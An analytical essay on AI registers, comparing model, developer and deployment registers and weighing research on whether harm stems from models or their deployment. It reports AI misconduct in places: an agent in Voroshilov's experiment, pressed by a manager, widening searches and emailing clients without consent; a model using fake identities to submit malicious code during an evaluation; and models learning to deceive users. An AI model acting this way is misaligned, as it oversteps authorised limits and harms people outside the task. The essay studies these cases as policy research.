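# Registering AI deployments rather than AI models

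## What is registered when a deployment is registered?

An AI register is a list that a public body keeps of AI systems in use or under development, so that regulators, and sometimes the public, can see what exists and who is responsible for it. Governments routinely keep similar lists of companies, food factories, medical devices, industrial chemicals and radioactive sources. AI registers are recent. New York City started one in 2019 for the algorithmic tools its own agencies use, China announced one in 2021 for algorithms that can sway public opinion, and Amsterdam and Helsinki also have them.

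AI registers differ in what they list. A model register lists each AI model, meaning the trained network itself. A developer register, like the one New York State has opened for large AI companies, lists each company that builds models. A deployment register lists each case where an organisation uses AI. The type of register a government chooses limits what it can later find out, and the choice is hard to discuss without defining a few terms that people use loosely.

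### Models, systems and deployments

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often produced by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, to make an application that people can use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 policy and standards documents. It found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", many of them vague about the boundary between the two. To draw a sharper line, it proposes that a neural network model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them).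 Everything else belongs to the system, including the interface, so written instructions, connected databases and payment tools are part of the system too.

Courts and regulators have already faced the distinction between a model and its deployment. Sun and colleagues describe the AlienChat case in China, where a court convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material. The court faulted them rather than the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the model's behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, a service, over the personal data used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may have stayed in the model.

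A deployment is one organisation's use of one AI system for one purpose, in a particular setting and with effects on particular people. Other writers use the word for a point in the life of a system. The glossary of *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, defines deployment as the phase of a project in which a system goes into operation, and proposals for model registers often use it to mean the moment when the public gets access. A register entry could include the date of either, but neither could be the entry itself. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines 68 terms, but "deployment" is not one of them. The nearest, "putting into service", also refers to an event, the supply of a system for its first use.

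Article 3 does define the two parties involved. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Both definitions leave some cases unclear. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) discusses the difficulty of deciding how much control a client must have over outsourced development before the client becomes the provider. A city that hires a contractor to build a screening tool and runs it under the city's own name could be both provider and deployer.

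An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, to complete a task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, uses a narrower definition. A system had to work with little human oversight, pursue a high-level goal through several steps (in practice, at least three tool calls on its own), change things in its environment, and adapt to new tasks. The index also excludes products with a single narrow speciality and tools that a company uses only internally. These limits suit a catalogue of prominent products, but a register of deployments would have to include narrow and in-house agents, since these can also spend money or delete files.

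### One model, three deployments

Suppose a company trains one model and sells access to three customers, who all use the same trained network. A school gives its pupils a homework tutor that runs on the model. A city uses the model to screen benefit applications and choose which ones a caseworker should examine first. A manufacturer uses it to buy supplies and lets it pay up to €5,000 an order without a human signature.

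| Register | Entries | What each entry would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model register | 1 | The model: its size, training, test results and general function |
| Developer register | 1 | The company that trained it: name, address, contact person |
| Deployment register | 3 | **School:** homework tutor; affects pupils; can read their answers, cannot change their marks |
| | | **City:** screens benefit applications; affects applicants; can read files and rank them, cannot refuse a claim |
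| | | **Firm:** orders supplies; affects suppliers and the firm's own budget; can pay up to €5,000 an order |

Each deployment entry ends with the system's permissions, meaning what it may read, change, spend or decide. Only the firm's system is plainly an agent. Each organisation chose its own system's permissions, and the company that trained the model may never learn of them.

The real ratio of models to deployments is much more lopsided than one to three. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied depend on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms on which customers build their own agents, and each of those agents would be a separate deployment once in use. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product. The platform cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use it, and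 the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, so neither could complete a registry entry alone.

A register needs rules for counting deployments. A second school with the same tutor adds a fourth entry because the organisation and the pupils are different. If the city also uses its system to rank applications for housing, that new purpose adds a fifth. A change of model is harder to classify. If the city replaces the model in its screening tool with a newer one, a register could treat the result as a new deployment or as an update to the old one. A register might borrow the AI Act's test of "substantial modification", which is broadly a change that the provider's first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the law or alters the intended purpose.

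### Where the idea of a model register came from

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) made an early call for a national model register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They complained that governments knew only what AI companies had chosen to disclose. They wanted the law to require developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then the strongest public model, to tell a secure government office about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The office would keep this information confidential and would not receive the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so that customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. They contrasted this confidential registry with the draft AI Act of the time,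 which would have put such models in a public database.

Hadfield then co-wrote a full design with three others, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). The register was meant to let governments monitor the most advanced models, help them enforce rules against identifiable models, give them a basis for new rules, and build technical expertise in the public sector. To keep it light, the design included no licence or safety standard, and the register would mostly gather information that developers already had.

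Their illustrative thresholds would have left out every model released before 2024. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) or 10¹⁴ tokens (small units of text or other data), or if it had at least 10¹² parameters active in use. For models with a bearing on weapons, biology, cyberattacks or self-replication the computing threshold fell to 10²³. The developer would then report:

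- its legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact;
- the model's name, family, version, market status and release date;
- which of the weights (the trained parameters), training data and source code outsiders can obtain;
- the total number of parameters and the average number active in use;
- the computing power spent on training, later fine-tuning included;
- the amount and types of training data, but not their sources or copyright status;
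- a high-level description of the architecture;
- the total capacity of the hardware, and whether the model runs in a commercial cloud;
- the security measures around the weights, data and code;
- any evaluations the developer has carried out, with results;
- what the model does, its main purposes, and major alternative uses that came to light in development;
- how the developer monitors the model after release.

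Only the last two items bear on where the model is used, and they would not answer that question. McKernon and colleagues accept that a general model's uses are too many to list. They suggest that any developer could easily supply a description such as "This model generates strings of text based on prompts." That description is equally true of the tutor, the benefit screening and the purchasing agent. The proposal does include major clients and government contracts, but as optional items that may be "less vital or practical to share".

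This limit was deliberate. McKernon and colleagues recognise that a system in a high-risk field can be dangerous even when its model falls below every threshold. They recommend that governments list such fields and impose separate safety requirements there, as the AI Act does. The Act's database of high-risk systems selects entries largely by what a system is for. McKernon and colleagues also count New York City's 2019 scheme as the first significant model register, although its entries gave the agency, the tool, the date it came into use and its purpose, which are the fields of a deployment register.

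Developers would have to file before a model's public release, and the entry would be checked twice a year. Similar models could share a family entry, and a new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded its predecessors by a set margin, for instance 20% in size. McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly all of this confidential, but anyone could use a search tool to check whether a model is registered. Because filing is tied to public release, even a very capable model would never have to be registered if it were used only in internal deployment, meaning inside the company that developed it. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm before release, and hope that governments will eventually examine models earlier.

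### Use and context

A deployment register needs fields for purpose and setting, and the question "what is it for?" is too vague to fill them. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, by Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM Research (2025), offers a more precise vocabulary. Its starting point is that developers used to train a model for one problem, such as whether to approve a loan, so a description of the model also described its use. A foundation model can serve many purposes, so a description of the model is no longer enough to describe its use.

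Piorkowski and colleagues distinguish between use case, use and context. A *use case* is a broad domain of the sort that appears in regulations, such as "hiring and promotion". A *use* is the specific problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews. *Context* covers who interacts with the model, who receives its output, and what that output becomes part of. If the analysis of the interviews leaves the company, the context changes and brings new risks, even though the use is the same. Context also affects how much accuracy matters. A low rate of false summaries may matter little for someone reading about a film but a great deal for someone relying on a contract.

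In the city's entry, the use case is public benefits and the use is choosing which applications a caseworker examines first. The context is that caseworkers see the ranking, applicants do not, and a low rank may mean a longer wait for money. Most of what an applicant would want to know is in the context. Piorkowski and colleagues' sample questionnaire has a separate question about people whom a model's output may affect "even if they never interact with the model themselves". Other questions cover the expected users, the model's role in any larger process, the input data, and whether malicious outsiders could send inputs and see the results. None covers what the system may spend, change or decide. The sample includes only a handful of risks, but this gap means permissions need their own field. An entry for the firm's purchasing agent could describe its use and users correctly and still leave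 out the €5,000.

### Coverage, completeness and timeliness

Three measures describe how well a register works. Coverage is the share of things that should be registered that actually are. Completeness is the share of required fields in existing entries that are properly filled in. Timeliness is the share of entries and updates that arrive by the deadline.

A hypothetical city has 40 deployments that its rules require it to register. The register has 30 entries, so coverage is 75%. Each entry has 20 required fields, and officials have properly filled in 480 of the resulting 600, so completeness is 80%. Over the year the register received 30 new entries and 20 updates, and 35 of these 50 filings met the deadline, so timeliness is 70%. All 40 deployments together should have 800 completed fields, so a resident who looks up a random field for a random deployment will find an answer only 60%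 of the time, even though each of the three figures sounds tolerable.

These percentages depend on what the denominator includes. Ten filings in this city never arrived, and if they count as late, timeliness drops from 70% to 58% (35 of 60). Coverage is the hardest figure to obtain because the register doesn't show which entries are missing. It also depends on the rules, so a city that extends the duty to register to minor tools will see its coverage fall immediately, even if it has hidden nothing. Duplicates can have the opposite effect. In Germany, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), the same AI application sometimes appears on several platforms under different names or with different descriptions, so counting entries can overstate the total.

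Overall completeness is easy to misread because it can hide gaps in particular areas. Staufer and colleagues tried to fill 45 fields for each of their 30 agents from public sources. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, so the data were 83% complete. But they found nothing for 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, so that part was only 44% complete.

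## Does the risk lie in the model or in where it is used?

People who want governments to register deployments tend to make two claims. The first is that the harm AI does varies more from one deployment to another than from one model to another. The second is that the legal duty to report on a system, or to keep it safe, should fall on the organisation that runs the deployment. The first can be true even if the second is false. A city that uses AI to screen benefit applications may do far more harm than a school that uses it as a homework tutor, whichever model each buys. But a government may still do better to put the duty on the companies that train the models, because it can inspect ten companies but not a million offices.

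A government could want a list of deployments even if it believed that all the danger came from the model. If a model turned out to be faulty, the list would show where it was in use, just as a carmaker recalling cars with a badly designed brake needs a list of who owns them.

### Putting numbers on the first claim

A rough formula helps to pin down the claim of fact. Over a year, adding up every deployment:

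expected harm = sum of (number of uses) × (chance of harmful failure, given the model and the deployment) × (severity of a failure in that deployment)

The model affects risk only through the chance of failure, which also depends on the deployment. The same model may read typed forms in English well and handwritten ones in Somali badly. The number of uses and the severity of a failure depend on the deployment.

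In this example, which uses invented figures, a school tutor answers 200,000 questions a year and a benefits office system ranks 10,000 applications. A harmful failure in the tutor is an explanation that misleads a pupil, at a cost of €2 in wasted study time. A harmful failure in the office is a wrongly low rank that the caseworker does not notice, so that a family waits weeks for money it needs, at a cost of €600. With model A, each system fails once in every hundred uses, so the tutor does 200,000 × 0.01 × €2 = €4,000 of harm a year and the office system does 10,000 × 0.01 × €600 = €60,000.

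| Model | Tutor's failure rate | Tutor's yearly harm | Office's failure rate | Office's yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | €4,000 | 1% | €60,000 |
| B | 0.2% | €800 | 0.2% | €12,000 |
| C | 2% | €8,000 | 0.1% | €6,000 |

Model B fails a fifth as often as model A at every task, so both harms drop to a fifth and the office remains 15 times as harmful as the tutor. Changing the failure rate by the same factor in both deployments doesn't change the ranking, because the gap between them comes from uses times severity, which is €6 million for the office and €400,000 for the tutor. The tutor becomes the more harmful of the two only if a model fails more than 15 times as often in the school as in the office. Model C does, because it reads forms very well and explains fractions badly.

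So a regulator with time to visit only one of the two places could choose without considering the model, unless the models on the market are as uneven as C. But the model matters for bringing down the total, because replacing A with B in both places would remove €51,200 of the €64,000, nearly 13 times what closing the tutor would remove.

Either the deployment or the model could account for more of the variation in harm. In this example, the number of uses multiplied by the severity of a failure differs 15-fold between the deployments, while the failure rate in either deployment differs tenfold between the best and worst models. Real deployments probably differ by much more than 15-fold, since they range from film summaries to drug doses, but failure rates also differ greatly between old, small models and new, large ones. Experiments that change the deployment while keeping the model fixed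 can measure part of this variation.

The failure rate depends partly on the deployer. Suppose model A misjudges 5% of applications and caseworkers catch four in five of those mistakes, which leaves the 1% in the table. If the city lets the system act on its own ranking to save money, all 5% end in harm, and the yearly harm rises from €60,000 to €300,000. Without any change to the model, the new permissions multiply the harm by five, the same factor by which switching from A to B reduced it.

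### The argument from context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that risk depends on where a model is used. They argue that, with a few exceptions, one cannot ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing. An email urging someone to open an attachment before a deadline can be ordinary work correspondence. A malicious attachment makes it an attack, but the model that writes the text has no access to the attachment. A developer who wanted the model to refuse every phishing email would therefore have to make it refuse ordinary emails too.

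Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask is about synthetic biology in general, so a model that was sure never to help one would have to turn away all bioengineers. Propagandists can mislead people without lying. They cite research in which true but misleading posts raised vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did, and even a strictly honest model could supply material for such posts by summarising news stories accurately.

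The argument rests on what information is available to the model, and its strength depends on how much legitimate use a refusal would block. Narayanan and Kapoor allow two exceptions, sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text, where the output is a problem however it is used. They first included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew this exception after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all nude images, because this blocks little legitimate use compared with refusing all email. This concedes a fair amount, because it means a model-level rule can be sensible even when the model lacks the context, provided a blanket ban blocks little legitimate use.

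The phishing example is also weaker than it once was, because it assumes a model that only writes the email. An agent that researches the victim, writes the message, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has access to most of the context.

The essay gives a register weaker support than it appears to, because it is mainly about misuse and phishers will not register their deployments. The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are email scanners, lists of malicious web addresses and monitoring by whoever hosts the model. A deployment register would be more useful against accidents and bias in systems that organisations run openly, but they think their argument applies "less strongly" there and do not develop it fully.

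Better evidence on accidents comes from a hospital tool discussed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Epic, an American health records company, sold software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software looked accurate in the company's internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, so the developer's test results alone would have given the wrong failure rate. However, the case does not show that the setting caused the failures, because a poor model with a flattering test would have produced the same gap. Telling the two apart would require results from several hospitals that used the tool differently.

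Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, puts the context view most strongly. Saparning defines a deployment as a model together with its data, the actions the system can take, the role of humans in its decisions, the means of overriding it or shutting it down, and its intended use. Assessors would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk (the probability and severity of harm), alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. A deployment would receive a certificate to run only if all five scores reached thresholds the jurisdiction had set for that field, so good accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch. Authorities could revoke the certificate after an incident, and Saparning expects insurers to refuse cover to anyone without one.

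According to Saparning, safety work at the level of the model "will always fail", because institutional disasters come from the setting, the operator's incentives, missing overrides, missing logs and harm to outsiders, none of which is a property of a model. Saparning's own material does not support the "always". The model is the first of the six parts of a deployment, so a new model can change the score. One of the examples is a discriminatory healthcare algorithm, which Saparning blames on unregulated deployment. But elsewhere Saparning describes the flaw as predicting patients' costs instead of their health. That mistake is in what the developers trained the model to predict, so it would affect every hospital that bought the model.

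The scheme also judges deployments one at a time. None of its six parts records the number of uses, so ten thousand deployments could each pass narrowly while their total harm kept growing. The scheme has not been tried on any real system, and because it is a licensing scheme, deployers would have to do far more than they would under a register. A government could accept everything Saparning writes about the causes of harm and still conclude that it can manage only a register.

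### Harms that travel with the model

O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Misuse of a very capable model is the clearest case for model-level measures.

The formula shows why if we add to the invented figures a gang that uses a model to break into hospital computers, a deployment that no official list would ever contain. The gang makes five attempts a year, and each success does €20 million of damage. With an old model that gives a one in a thousand chance of success, the expected harm is €100,000 a year. With a new model that raises the chance to one in twenty, it is €5 million. The number of attempts and the damage per success stay the same, so the whole fiftyfold increase comes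 from the model. The new model might also be an excellent tutor. Greater capability tends to make accidents rarer and attacks more successful, and a single verdict on whether a model is "safer" hides this.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download and alter them, remove the safeguards and run the model in private, and the developer cannot recall it. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on offensive cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These estimates give an idea of how long the world has to prepare. One company decides once to publish the weights, before any of the resulting deployments exist, so that decision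 could be captured by a model register but not by a deployment register.

The evidence on cyber risk has changed since 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection beyond what existing tools allowed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise with a run of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026. Lambert also took the strain on security teams, as more people and money went into patching, to be a sign that the system was working.

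Some harms come from the model itself, even when the user has no bad intentions. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper mainly about regulating companies, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe that if a model learns to deceive people, it will learn this during training. Its users will have little chance of noticing, and may be the people it deceives. A model's behaviour also doesn't always stay within the deployment that a register entry describes. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that an Anthropic model used fake identities to submit malicious code to the public site GitHub during a July 2026 evaluation by AISI.

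Rules about models do not protect a family waiting for benefits from a city that uses AI if the city's model falls below every threshold. They also become much less effective after a model is openly released, because a register can still show where the model came from but gives no one control over the people running it.

Kapoor and Narayanan expand on that weakness in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight Institute. They accept that attackers, unlike businesses, can use AI without first going through slow organisational adoption. Their forecast of gradual economic change depends on that slowness, so it offers no reassurance about misuse. But they object to restricting models as the main defence. Nuclear non-proliferation worked tolerably well because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical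 bottleneck, they argue, and a determined state can match the leading models within months. Governments that kept trying to restrict models would need ever wider powers over what companies may release and what researchers may publish, and a single breakthrough that made training cheap could undo the effort.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put the money into resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would fund bug bounties that reach beyond technology companies, help with defence for schools and hospitals, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In terms of the formula, resilience lowers an attack's chance of success and the damage it does, whichever model the attacker has. They acknowledge that this will be hard. Early internet worms temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might do so again, with small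 public bodies among the most exposed. They also grant that limiting access to the strongest models may help in the short run.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set this within a broader position, between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to fit AI into existing institutions without changing them. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they don't want to rely only on alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people intend, or on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They want a broad range of defences, with resilience at the centre.

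This thesis is milder than the title of the 2024 essay and easier to defend. Accepting it means believing that model-level measures will not be enough, but not that safety is absent from the model. It also gives a reason, largely unrelated to blame, to want information about deployments. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure specific benefits and harms of AI as people adopt it, and researchers cannot do that well without knowing where organisations use it. RAND, an American research organisation, reasons similarly about competition between countries, arguing that a durable strategy depends less on how a country develops models than on how it deploys them and on the society around them.

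### Gains made outside the model

Model registers usually select entries by the computing power used in training, on the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do. In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is becoming less accurate. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They describe three main sources of "non-model gains", which are improvements in capability that do not come from a better base model.

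Inference gain comes from letting a model use more computing power on each answer. With one such technique, a small open-weight Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A register that ranked these models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order for those tasks.

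Systems gain comes from the tools, elaborate instructions, and scaffolding that developers build around a model. Scaffolding is software that runs the model through many steps or coordinates several copies of it. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Outsiders can build such systems too. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

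Asset gain comes from connecting a model to something its developer never had, such as classified data on software flaws or a government's records on dangerous pathogens. The gain is hard to estimate because the assets are secret. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

All this counts against rules that look only at models before release, but it does not prove the context view. The gains are in capability, while the argument from context concerns harm, which also depends on who is affected. Scaffolding is also no more tied to one setting than a model is, since hundreds of organisations can copy the same tool. Goemans and colleagues point out that once somebody works out how to build a scaffold, the method spreads freely. Of the three gains, only asset gain is specific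 to the place of use, since it depends on what a particular organisation holds. The failure rate in the formula therefore depends on the model, the system around it and the setting, and a record of any one of them leaves out the other two.

Goemans and colleagues also address the objection that the base model still limits what scaffolding can achieve. Most of the striking demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the model remains the best place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues reply that as low-cost systems become more capable, more people can achieve something dangerous, even if the most advanced results still need the best model. This is a reasonable point about the number of attackers, but it doesn't answer the objection about the model's limits. They also expect better models to make complex scaffolding more rewarding, so the effects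 of better models and better scaffolding multiply. They therefore conclude only that governments should keep model-level rules and add to them.

Goemans and colleagues would not extend safety duties to everyone who builds on a model. They doubt that frontier safety practices would be feasible or useful for most systems, such as language-learning apps and customer service agents, which do not advance what AI can do. Extra duties make sense for the few providers whose systems are much more capable than the model inside them, though it is difficult to identify those few among a large number of providers. A register organised around capability would therefore leave out the benefits office, just as a compute threshold does.

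Widespread use creates a further problem that no single entry can show. If thousands of organisations rely on the same model, they all share its subtle flaws, and agents that interact in places such as financial markets can set off cascading failures. The expected-harm sum treats failures as separate events. When they happen together, the total harm may be greater than the sum, because a hundred benefits offices cannot lend each other staff if they all fail at the same time. A list of deployments that named the model behind each one would at least show how many organisations were exposed, while a model or developer register would show only the source of the flaw.

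### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with much of the context argument but reject the legal conclusion. They write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se", and that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model. They want the law to apply to the companies that develop the most advanced AI, five to ten firms in the United States. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one.

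One argument for regulating companies rather than models is that a company is easier to define. If a law counts training compute, its drafters must decide whether to include the computing used to produce synthetic training data, runs that crashed and restarted, and failed experiments. They must also decide when a modified model becomes a new one, which the designers of model registers handle with rules about model families and size margins. A company-based law avoids these questions. The developer would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models and systems. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

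Some dangers also do not come from any single model. A developer might protect an important algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a highly autonomous agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model trained on secret data about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI firms to banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products do not usually become more dangerous after leaving the factory.

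Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against rules that attach to uses, because legislators cannot foresee the uses of a general-purpose technology and because the burden falls on too many people. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to jobs, credit, healthcare or similar services. Advertising a vacancy on social media might have counted, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, and so might using a chatbot to help draft the job description. They imagine a small business facing this question. By their own account the bill covered only larger users, but a larger employer would have faced the same uncertainty. A register entry might take an hour, far less than an impact assessment, but a deployment register would also have to define what counts as a use. If the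 definition were vague, the register would either fill up with job advertisements or stay empty.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to their own scheme. The first is that companies could split their research spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. The pair think courts and regulators could handle this, as they already do with banks under common control, because so few firms are involved that evasion would be obvious. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose makers spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they "do not have any very good answer" if that happens. Goemans and colleagues add that company-level rules work poorly for open-weight models, may favour established firms and can become a paperwork exercise.

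In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, whether or not its weights are public, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Although they stress context, they do not put the main legal burden on the deployer. They appeal to the principle of the least-cost avoider, under which the law places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A host can look back over hundreds of queries from one account, which is much easier than judging a single request as it comes in. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should, morally, also bear some of the cost of harmful uses, but they see no legal way to make them.

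The same principle gives deployers a smaller duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, out of their proposal, and a company-based law for frontier developers would not cover the city's screening tool. Even a developer covered by such a law could not report that a low rank means weeks without money, or that the city has just withdrawn the caseworkers. The city can easily report both, because it made the arrangements. HB 1709 would have required much more of deployers, including answers to technical questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan think even expert researchers might struggle with. Under a deployment register, the provider could answer those questions, and the city would report only what the system is for, whom it affects and what it may do without a human.

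## What happens when the model stays the same and the deployment changes?

In the expected-harm formula, the chance of failure depends on both the model and the deployment. The simplest way to see the deployment's effect is to keep the model the same and change what surrounds it. Voroshilov (2026) did this with a simulated Hong Kong asset manager in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*. The paper's subtitle is "Deployment Practice, Not Model Capability, Determines Agentic Compliance". The experiment supports the claim that deployment practice determines compliance much better than the claim that model capability doesn't.

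### The asset manager's emails

Voroshilov invented a firm with 38 staff, a compliance consultant who comes in two days a month, and nobody responsible for security. Its AI agent had six simulated tools: one to search the firm's contacts, two to look up portfolios, two to list and open documents, and one to send emails. The database held 415 synthetic contact records with flaws typical of a small office's records, such as blank consent fields and duplicate entries that contradicted each other.

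The agent's job was to email quarterly results to current clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the version of the database that most runs used, 14 people qualified. Marketing to someone in Hong Kong without their consent can carry up to three years in prison.

The agent received one of two sets of written instructions. One named the task and the three conditions in a single sentence. The other said only, "You help the team with client communications and quarterly reporting." Voroshilov thinks small firms usually deploy agents with the second kind of instructions, because the rules exist only in the compliance officer's head. The firm has the same legal obligations under both.

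Each time the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained that the emails had gone to too few people. The longest version had six of these messages, and in the most forceful one the manager asked for "a serious number by end of day". The manager never named a group to add or gave permission to drop a condition.

Most experimental conditions had 15 runs. In ten runs without pressure, the agent always searched on all three criteria. Even then, between one and five recipients per run had duplicate records that disagreed, so the firm could not have proved they were eligible. Voroshilov counts these cases as data failures and excludes them from the drift figures.

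In runs with six messages, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs (27%) when its instructions named the conditions, and in 13 of 15 (87%) when they were vague. The abstract gives the lower figure as 2 of 15, but that comes from runs with only three messages. Its comparison therefore changes the amount of pressure as well as the instructions, although Voroshilov describes the pressure as the same. If the instructions made no difference, the probability of a gap at least as large as 4 against 13 would be about 0.0025 (two-sided Fisher's exact test), compared with about 0.00015 for the abstract's pairing. The corrected comparison still shows an effect, but naming the conditions looks less protective than the abstract suggests.

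The abstract also misstates how many people lacked consent. Voroshilov writes that the agent contacted up to 220 people, 94% of them without demonstrable consent. In that run, 206 of the 220 (94%) were outside the authorised audience, but only 131 (60%) lacked consent, and the criminal offence concerns consent.

### Searching, sending and the state of the records

Voroshilov separates *query drift*, in which the agent widens its search beyond the authorised audience, from *action drift*, in which it contacts people outside that audience. After repeated complaints about numbers, the agent widened its search in all 30 runs, 15 with clear instructions and 15 with vague ones. In 11 of the 15 runs with clear instructions, it still emailed only the authorised audience, so checking only the sent emails would have revealed nothing wrong, although searches in this condition had returned as many as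 213 ineligible contacts.

The drift appeared only under persistent pressure. A single request to broaden the outreach caused no drift of either kind in five runs, and neither did complaints about dull content in ten. Counting every wide search as drift is also strict, because an agent might need to check the other records to explain to its manager why nobody else qualifies. Voroshilov leaves open whether retrieving the records would itself break Hong Kong law.

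The firm's records influenced which condition the agent dropped. Voroshilov built versions of the database that differed only in how well the firm had recorded consent.

| Version of the database | Eligible | If the agent ignores investor class | If the agent ignores consent | Condition the agent dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 14 | 94 | 140 | Investor class |
| Consent-locked | 8 | 19 | 140 | Consent, in all 15 runs |

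Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever condition is "cheapest in candidate volume". This does not quite fit the numbers, because ignoring consent would have produced the longest list in both versions. The agent seems instead to protect consent until dropping the other condition would add almost nobody. On either explanation, two firms with the same agent and the same instructions would break different rules because their old paperwork differs, and testing the model alone would not show which rules each firm would break.

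Voroshilov then added four controls to the vague deployment: a statement of purpose repeated at every turn, a search tool that refused to look beyond the authorised audience, a log, and a check before each email. The agent contacted no ineligible people in 15 runs. The experiments do not fully support Voroshilov's claim that each control is sufficient by itself. The log does not change the agent's behaviour, and of the other three controls, Voroshilov tested only the check before each email without the other two. In those runs, the agent tried to email ineligible people two to twelve times per run, and the check stopped every attempt.

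### Does the title hold?

An experiment has to vary both deployment practice and model capability to show that the first matters and the second does not. Voroshilov writes that the choice of model "mattered far less, in our data", but nearly all of the runs used one model, deepseek-chat. The replication consisted of two runs of the vague condition on GPT-4o, which Voroshilov cut off after 40 steps to save money. One had emailed 28 ineligible people by then, and the other ended as the model was announcing that it would widen its search further. A second model can therefore fail in the same way, but two unfinished runs are not enough to estimate how often. Nobody knows whether GPT-4o would have done better with clear instructions, or whether a different model would have coped with vague ones.

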